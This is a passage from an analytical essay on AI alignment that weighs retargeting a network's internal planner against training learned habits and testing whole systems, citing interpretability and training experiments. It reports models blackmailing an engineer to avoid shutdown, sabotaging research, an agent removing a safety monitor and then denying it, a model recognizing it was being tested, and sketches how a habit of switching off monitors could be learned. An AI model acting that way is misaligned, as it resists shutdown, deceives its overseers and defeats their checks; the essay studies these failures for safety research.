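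Finally, developers have to find the search process and the target concept, and connect them. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent Update Post* (2024) points out that it may be enough to find the part that sets the goal, without understanding the whole search. But developers must then know which goal they want and how the network would encode it. Even recognizing a search could be difficult. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that researchers have clear examples of search algorithms but little idea what kind a network would learn. Wentworth expected developers to have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from developing before they intervened.

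If all this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a network to pursue the goal its developers chose, but not outer alignment, the problem of choosing a good goal. Wentworth did not consider the method safe enough for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Wentworth also suggested that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. This is the weakest part of the case, because a planner with one goal built into all its machinery could be just as dangerous as one with a replaceable goal, and much harder to correct.

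### Goals and the habits that serve them

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised the main objections in the comments on Wentworth's post. Shah thought advanced systems would probably not contain a retargetable search, partly because the idea that they would is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and the evidence for it is weak. Search also uses a lot of computation. A model that can do 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might well compare 10 or even a million plans, but then most of the difficulty is in proposing good candidates.

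Improving the proposed plans can help as much as comparing many more of them. If the quality of proposed plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. Learned rules that improved every proposal by the difference would do as well with only 10 candidates. Selection still has a considerable effect, but changing the goal used to choose among plans does little good if the rules never propose one that serves the new goal.

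Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to equate search with trying out plans blindly. The two then discussed A\*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A\* keeps a list of places it could explore next and always picks the place *n* with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here *g* is the length of the route so far, and *h* is the estimated distance still to go. Suppose squares P and Q in a maze are both 3 steps from the start, and their estimated distances to the exit are 4 and 9. A\* explores P first because its total is 7 and Q's is 12. Suppose the exit then moves, so that it is 7 steps from P and 2 from Q. With updated estimates, the totals are 10 and 5, so A\* explores Q first. With the old estimates, it still explores P first and wastes time there.

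Shah argued that retargeting a search means changing both the goal and the estimates, and that nobody knows how to produce good estimates for a goal like human values. Wentworth replied that a general search can produce its own estimates. Straight-line distance, the estimate from the earlier maze example, works for every destination, and many other useful rules also depend on the environment rather than the goal.

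Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole system is one search for one goal, and training is likely to fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. In the second, other parts of the system call a search routine with many different subgoals, so it isn't clear which goal to replace. Wentworth had the second design in mind and proposed replacing only the goal of the "outermost call," so that the routine could still set its own subgoals in service of the new goal. Shah accepted that a network could learn this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but still expected real systems to rely more on learning specific to their training.

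Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people already accept arbitrary tasks in their jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice or shipping books abroad by Christmas. But Wentworth added that most people usually "operate out of cache," relying on stored responses. Someone whose search had a single fixed target would behave very differently from a normal person.

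Mark Xu, another commenter, argued that the best systems would be the hardest to retarget. The chess engine Stockfish combines a general search with many specialized rules for judging who is winning. If it were retargeted to maximize its number of pawns, the search would still run, but the rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Xu expected the loss in performance to be closer to that from using an outdated machine-learning method than to that from a tenfold slowdown. A retargeted system might then lose out to competitors that kept their original goals.

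Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero experiments support Xu on this point. In Sokoban, searching without guidance from the learned policy did worse than not searching at all, even though the goal had not changed. Guidance toward the wrong goal could make search perform even worse.

Wentworth answered that most of the danger would come from general systems, not highly specialized ones. Xu replied that people are general too, yet they are far better at some goals than others. Another commenter accepted the loss of efficiency but thought it might not matter, because if developers could retarget all the relevant systems, those systems would only have to pursue the new goal well enough, not as well as the old one. This argument depends on how much competition there is and on whether every developer would accept lower efficiency.

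### Vague targets and imperfect tools

Even a network with a suitable search process may lack a precise enough goal. Training makes a concept only as exact as the task requires. To predict how people write about helpful assistants, a model may not need to distinguish what a user wants from what the user would approve of, because the two nearly always coincide in text. A planner that aims for this concept of helpfulness would consider plans unlike anything in the text, including some that win approval by misleading the user. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because the concept is vague.

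The quality of the tools may matter even more. Shah preferred methods that still help when interpretability only partly succeeds. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and point out problems to a judge. If the tools show only which neurons are active, a debater can still use this to warn that its opponent is thinking about making a pathogen. Retargeting can't use such partial information. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main reasons they disagreed.

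In intermediate cases, connecting a search to a roughly correct goal might improve a weak system. But small errors in the goal do more harm when the planner is strong, so the goal has to be more accurate in the systems that most need alignment.

### Systems with built-in planners

Some of these difficulties disappear if people design the search themselves, because they then know that it exists and where it is. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that the method also suits model-based reinforcement learning, in which programmers supply the planning procedure. Developers could look for concepts in the system's learned model of the world and set the value of each one high, low or neutral.

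Byrnes listed several remaining problems. Developers must decide which concepts to value and by how much. The concepts may stop making sense as the system learns more or considers inventive plans. A young system needs safe surroundings until it has learned the concepts developers want it to value. The system's own intentions may be especially hard to read, because researchers can't find them just by showing it an image or a sentence and recording which neurons respond.

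This reply shows that retargeting does not depend on the mesa-optimization argument, but the reply applies only to systems built this way. The ordinary language models described earlier have no separate planner whose values developers can set. Adding an external search program, as FLARE does, makes the search easy to find, but the language model's learned preferences can still influence the search's result.

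### Plans that researchers can edit, and goals they have not found

Experiments on trained agents support parts of Wentworth's picture. Researchers have redirected several agents by changing their internals, but none of these changes gave a planner an arbitrary new goal.

| Agent | What researchers changed | Effect | What is missing for retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | The stored route | It solves the same level another way | A way to make it want something other than a solved level |
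| Maze agent | The apparent position of the cheese | It often goes to another place | A way to set goals other than reaching a place |
| Craftax agent | At most 1% of its weights, copied from a retrained agent | It takes up the retrained agent's task | A way to set a goal without training for it first |

The Sokoban agent is the most important case because it has the clearest evidence of planning. Edits by Bush and colleagues changed the route the agent took to solve a level, while its goal stayed the same. Taufeeque and colleagues controlled the agent more precisely by editing the channels that store its plan. Editing the channels for box and agent movements together changed the agent's action in 88.1% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe-based edits.

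Taufeeque and colleagues looked for what the network values and found that the activity representing a route also represents how attractive the route is, much like the value estimates in reinforcement learning. The network's preference for short routes is a by-product of how its weights extend routes, so no separate component stores the preference where someone could overwrite it. Eight channels mainly mark targets. Editing them might send boxes to other squares, but the agent would still push boxes to marked places. The researchers leave identifying the goals of such networks to future work.

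This is weak evidence against Wentworth's expectation that varied training produces a replaceable goal, because every Sokoban level has the same goal and training never rewarded the network for accepting a different one. *Searching for Goals* describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban, so its author turned to Craftax, where an agent has many things to do. The failure to find a common goal input in Craftax is stronger evidence, though that agent showed no sign of long-range planning either. The post suggests that agents built on language models may be easier to redirect, because their training text covers almost any goal.

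*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives that suggestion some support. The researchers gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, 253 programming tasks that each listed two to four steps, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads whose output represents the next step. They took this output three tokens before the model began the code for a step and inserted it into another run, where the model had no other information about the task. In that run, the model could describe the coming step in words more than 90% of the time.

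The same output could also redirect the model. When the researchers moved this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the step in C++ about 87% of the time on average. The representation therefore specified the step but not how to carry it out. The scoring was generous, since a description or program counted if it matched a substantial part of the step.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and continues with whatever remains. It does not seem to store the current step. When the researchers changed what the heads read from the task description mid-step, the model switched to a different step.

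Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a goal input, but the goals were instructions in the prompt, and anyone could have changed them by editing the text. Retargeting matters most for goals that training left in the weights and no prompt mentions. The experiment also doesn't show that the model chose its steps by predicting their consequences, so the model may have been following instructions by habit.

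### Reading a planner without redirecting it

Developers might not need to replace a planner's goal if they could find out what it was. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested checking the goal as soon as a search process appeared. If the goal was wrong, developers would go back, change the training and try again. The specialized rules would then develop along with the right goal.

Screening networks for wrong goals works less well the more often training produces them. Suppose half of all training runs produce a wrong goal, and a detector catches 90% of those without ever rejecting a good one. Out of 100 runs, 50 good networks and 5 bad ones pass, so a network that passes has a 9% chance of having a wrong goal. If 95 of the 100 runs go wrong, 5 good networks and an average of 9.5 bad ones pass, and that chance rises to 66%. Retraining until a network passes could also favor wrong goals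 that the detector can't recognize.

Tools for monitoring a planner during use are easier to build than tools for redirecting it. A probe can be useful for monitoring if it predicts what the network will do, even if adding the probe's direction to the network's activity has no effect. The network also doesn't need a precise concept of human values, because people can judge the plans the monitor reveals. An imperfect monitor may still catch many harmful plans, and it doesn't change the planner's goal.

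Partial information about a network's internal state can also show that a test result is unreliable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests but had recognized that they were tests. Its good behavior was therefore poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere. To discover such a problem, researchers need to know what the model represents about its situation, but they don't need to find a search process or a goal.

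A monitor has to cover every route through which a plan can affect behavior. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the 122 heads were enough to keep the coding model working when they blocked most other heads in the later layers from reading the relevant part of the prompt. But the model did nearly as well when they blocked the 122 heads instead, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250. Other heads can evidently supply the same information, so a system that watched or edited only the main ones could miss important information. The researchers also report that the heads' output gave information about a misaligned model's intentions, which suggests that such a monitor could be useful beyond programming tasks.

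Someone also has to recognize that a plan is harmful. In Sokoban, a program could read the agent's planned pushes and block any that would trap a box, without knowing the agent's goal. A plan is much harder to judge when its harm depends on consequences that no person has thought of. A wrong goal is so dangerous because it can lead to such plans, and a monitor that displays only the next few steps may be least helpful in catching them.

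## The case for aligning learned habits

If most of a network's behavior comes from stored responses, alignment has to work mainly on what creates them, which are the training data, the rewards, and the dispositions that both leave behind. Correcting a planner's goal would not change those responses. The agent described earlier makes 1% of its decisions by planning. If a harmful action from planning does ten times as much harm as one from habit, instead of a thousand times, habit causes 91% of the total harm.

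Habits also shape the planning itself. They can overrule a plan, as Leela's preference for cautious moves often did, and they usually supply the candidates that a planner compares. Suppose an agent's habits produce a particular harmful plan with probability *q* each time they propose something. The planner compares *n* independent proposals and, because its goal is wrong, picks the harmful plan whenever it comes up. The probability that the agent adopts it is

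$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is one in a million and *n* is 100, *P* is about one in 10,000. Training that makes the harmful proposal ten times rarer also makes the harmful choice about ten times rarer, even though the planner's goal is still wrong. But this protection weakens as the planner considers more proposals. With a million proposals and the original *q*, *P* is 63%.

### How far a system can depart from its past

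AI researcher Beren Millidge made a theoretical argument for this position. Millidge compares direct optimizers, which plan, with amortized optimizers, which rely on a learned policy. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways completely unlike its past behavior, because a deeper search can always find a different plan. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its network generalizes. Millidge thinks there are good reasons to doubt that any network can generalize arbitrarily far beyond its training data, so an amortized optimizer's behavior should stay close to what its training contained.

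Aligning an amortized optimizer depends on the choice of training examples as well as the goal, whereas only the goal matters for a direct optimizer with unlimited power. Extra computation mostly helps an amortized network imitate its examples more accurately, so a larger network should be safer if the examples give little probability to unsafe actions. The main danger is then that it generalizes wrongly. Millidge also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability from amortized systems, and thinks developers might be able to give them a general, fuzzy notion of human values, which would be a dangerously vague target for an unlimited direct optimizer.

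One commenter saw little difference between this distinction and the older idea of mesa-optimization. The objection is largely right, because a network trained by amortized optimization may still have learned to search. In a postscript, Millidge suggested that the fixed depth of a forward pass makes powerful search within it difficult. Another commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires. Model-free training has since produced at least a limited planner, the Sokoban network, so the safety argument applies to a particular network only if there is separate evidence that it does little planning.

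The claim about predictability also has a gap. Researchers can forecast how a larger network's errors will shrink on data like its training data, but not on unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can list all the ways an input might be unfamiliar.

Millidge originally predicted, with considerable uncertainty, that future systems would combine planning with learned habit and rely mostly on habit. In a later discussion, Millidge expected AI to move toward systems like AlphaGo, in which learned responses guide a search, and thought most of the danger lay in such systems. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied that direct optimization had not worked at scale in the past and that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search.

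### Values that depend on the context

Turner and Quintin Pope had proposed shard theory, an account of human values that many people also apply to AI. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner then worked, describes values as "shards", which are influences that particular contexts activate and that then affect decisions. When a friend's smile rewards someone, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Repeated rewards build a shard that favors friendship in similar situations. On this account, people don't need a single goal that all their decisions serve.

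A simple formula captures the idea:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\sum_i w_i(s)\,u_i(a)$$

Here *uᵢ*(*a*) is how strongly influence *i* favors action *a*, and *wᵢ*(*s*) is how active that influence is in situation *s*. The office assistant, for example, could reduce complaints by removing the complaint form. Suppose one influence favors fewer complaints and gives the removal a score of 2, while another opposes hiding information and gives it −1. The first always has a weight of 1. In a chat about company policy, the second has a weight of 3, so the total is −1 and the assistant leaves the form alone. When the assistant is editing the company's website, the second has a weight of only 1, so the total is +1 and the assistant removes the form.

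The scores are stored reactions, so the formula doesn't predict what happens after the form is gone. Such influences could also act on plans, favoring some and blocking others. Either way, a developer who wanted to retarget the assistant would have no single goal to replace, and would have to strengthen the second influence in the settings where it is weak.

The maze agent that was drawn to both the cheese and the corner fits this picture, as does the Craftax agent, whose different goals involved different weights. But both agents are small, and shard theory may tie values too closely to the situations where they were learned. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research on human learning and finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning. The theory leaves out top-down influences, which may help people apply what they learn about values in one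 situation to others. For example, a person who comes to see a practice as dishonest may give it up at work and at home without separate rewards in each place.

### Teaching the reasons for a response

Habits that a large language model learns in one setting may not carry over to another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in invented scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attributed this behavior in Claude 4 models largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When the models acted as agents with software tools, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned about how an AI behaves from general text, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario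 gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The AI refuses in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with the AI discussing its values | 30 million | about 3% |
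| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples looked least like the tests, because the AI in them had no dilemma of its own and no tools to act with. They worked only if the answers were good. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

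Kutasov and colleagues also describe a narrower habit that failed to generalize. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, so training on the test scenarios had mainly hidden a wider problem.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the reasons a model learns first can determine what it learns from later examples. They trained two copies of a Llama model on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to American culture. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more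 pro-American political positions.

The same method reduced harmful choices by agents that were about to be replaced. The rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning but no explanatory documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more examples, however, this simpler training matched the full method on Qwen3-32B.

Li and colleagues also compared a bare list of rules with two longer versions. After training on the bare list, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

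Rewarding good conduct in some situations can also improve it in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, while scores fell significantly on three evaluations. In another experiment, the added conversations were only about health, yet the model became less deceptive and exploited fewer loopholes in coding tasks. Earlier studies had found that harmful behavior can spread in a similar way, as models that learned to write insecure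 code also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

These results are good evidence that data and rewards can change behavior well beyond the situations they cover. They also support ErisApprentice's doubt about how local values are, at least in language models. It is less clear whether the new behavior is habit. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may have a stored response to a wider class of cases, or it may use the reason to judge possible actions before it chooses one. Either mechanism could produce the behavior that the experiments measured.

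### When learned responses are not safe

Millidge's reassurance depends on harmful actions being unlikely in the training data, but the text that language models learn from is full of fraud, threats and treacherous machines. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, Claude's blackmail was an ordinary continuation of a familiar kind of story, and the model did harm by staying close to its training data.

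Unfamiliar inputs can be dangerous even when they are rare, because a model may fail on them much more often. Suppose a model fails in one of every 10,000 familiar situations and one of every five unfamiliar ones, and only one situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In a million situations, it would fail about 100 times in familiar ones and 200 times in unfamiliar ones. Its overall failure rate would be only about 0.03%, but two thirds of the failures would come from situations that training hardly covered.

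A habit can also carry out a strategy that only a planner would have found. For example, an agent searching for ways to finish its tasks faster might discover that switching off a monitoring program helps. If developers then train a second model to imitate the fastest runs, it can learn to switch off the monitor whenever it sees one. The second model doesn't predict what the monitor would do, so a tool that detects planning would find nothing, and there is no goal to correct. Imitation can transfer much of a planner's skill to a stored policy, as it did in MuZero.

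Such a habit is less flexible than the planner it came from. If developers protect the monitor, the second model may keep issuing the old command, whereas the planner would search for another way. A copied habit is therefore easier to contain once someone notices it, but its first use may already have done the damage.

Habits can move far from where they began when a system repeatedly trains on its own choices. Suppose a system picks the best of ten proposals, trains on its choices until its habits match them, then repeats the process. A harmful plan that starts at one in a million proposals and is always picked when it appears reaches one in 100,000 after the first round. After six rounds it makes up 63% of proposals, as if one planner had compared a million of the original proposals at once. This happens even though no single round moves the habits far and each new policy stays close to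 the data it has just trained on.

Habits can also become parts of a planner. Suppose a plan needs five particular steps, and a model's habits produce the right next step one time in ten. The model would produce the whole plan once in 100,000 attempts. If it instead wrote down 20 proposals at each step, recognized the useful one when it appeared, and continued from there, it would complete the plan 52% of the time with 100 proposals in total. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for working this way, and the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A plan built from harmless habits can still be harmful, because the harm may lie in the order of the steps.

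### Judging the whole system

Many developers take a third approach and train, test and monitor the behavior of the complete system, whichever mechanism produces it. A deleted file or a false statement does the same harm whether or not the model planned it, and current tools can rarely determine whether it did. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI had to be able to catch and correct this without first establishing whether the agent had worked out the consequences.

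OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, takes this approach. Since October 29, 2026, the company has organized the document around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A model could meet these requirements on its conduct through planning, habit or both.

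Some details of the updated Model Spec are especially useful against planners. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new passage that forbids the model to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A list of banned actions would leave such routes open. Under another rule, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the situation looks like a test. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which give little guidance for difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness if OpenAI trained on similar examples, because in the Anthropic experiments the model learned relatively little from correct conduct without good explanations.

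Writing down the desired behavior doesn't produce it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which went against the company's own specification. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts its models do not yet fully reflect the specification and is exploring new training methods to help them learn its values.

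OpenAI therefore combines several checks. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behavior. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement-learning run on the company's most advanced models. OpenAI aspires to produce a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation.

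Testing the whole system cannot rule out rare failures, whichever mechanism produces its behavior. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. This bound assumes that real use resembles the tests and that the model behaves the same in both. A model that recognizes tests may break the second assumption.

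Knowing whether a model relies on habit or planning helps developers choose what to test next. For a model that relies on habit, the most informative new tests are unlike its training or contain cues that previously accompanied a harmful response. For a model that plans, the tests should offer a new way to reach a wrong goal, or more time to find one. Past behavior alone gives developers no principled way to choose among the many untested situations.

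### Findings that should change minds

If researchers switched off planning in a strong agent and its harmful actions continued at almost the same rate, people who want to concentrate on the planner should reconsider. The experiment would need controls like those proposed for the Sokoban network. The evidence would be especially strong if the remaining harmful actions included elaborate strategies, because planners are supposed to be able to find harmful actions that habits can't.

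The strongest evidence against the case for habits would be a model that was thoroughly trained in good conduct and the reasons for it, yet found more harmful plans the longer it was allowed to think. If developers blocked one plan and the model found another unlike anything in its training, better examples of good conduct would not be enough. Shard theory can be tested more specifically. If changing one internal representation of a goal made a general agent competently pursue a different goal across many unrelated settings, the agent's values would look much more like a single replaceable goal than the collection of local influences that shard theory describes.

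Supporters of the whole-behavior position should change their minds if researchers can use internal measurements to predict the new setting in which two models will behave very differently, even though both passed the same tests and audits and looked alike under monitoring. One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers would have to make them in advance for many pairs of models. The discovery that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized its tests is a partial example of what internal measurements can add.
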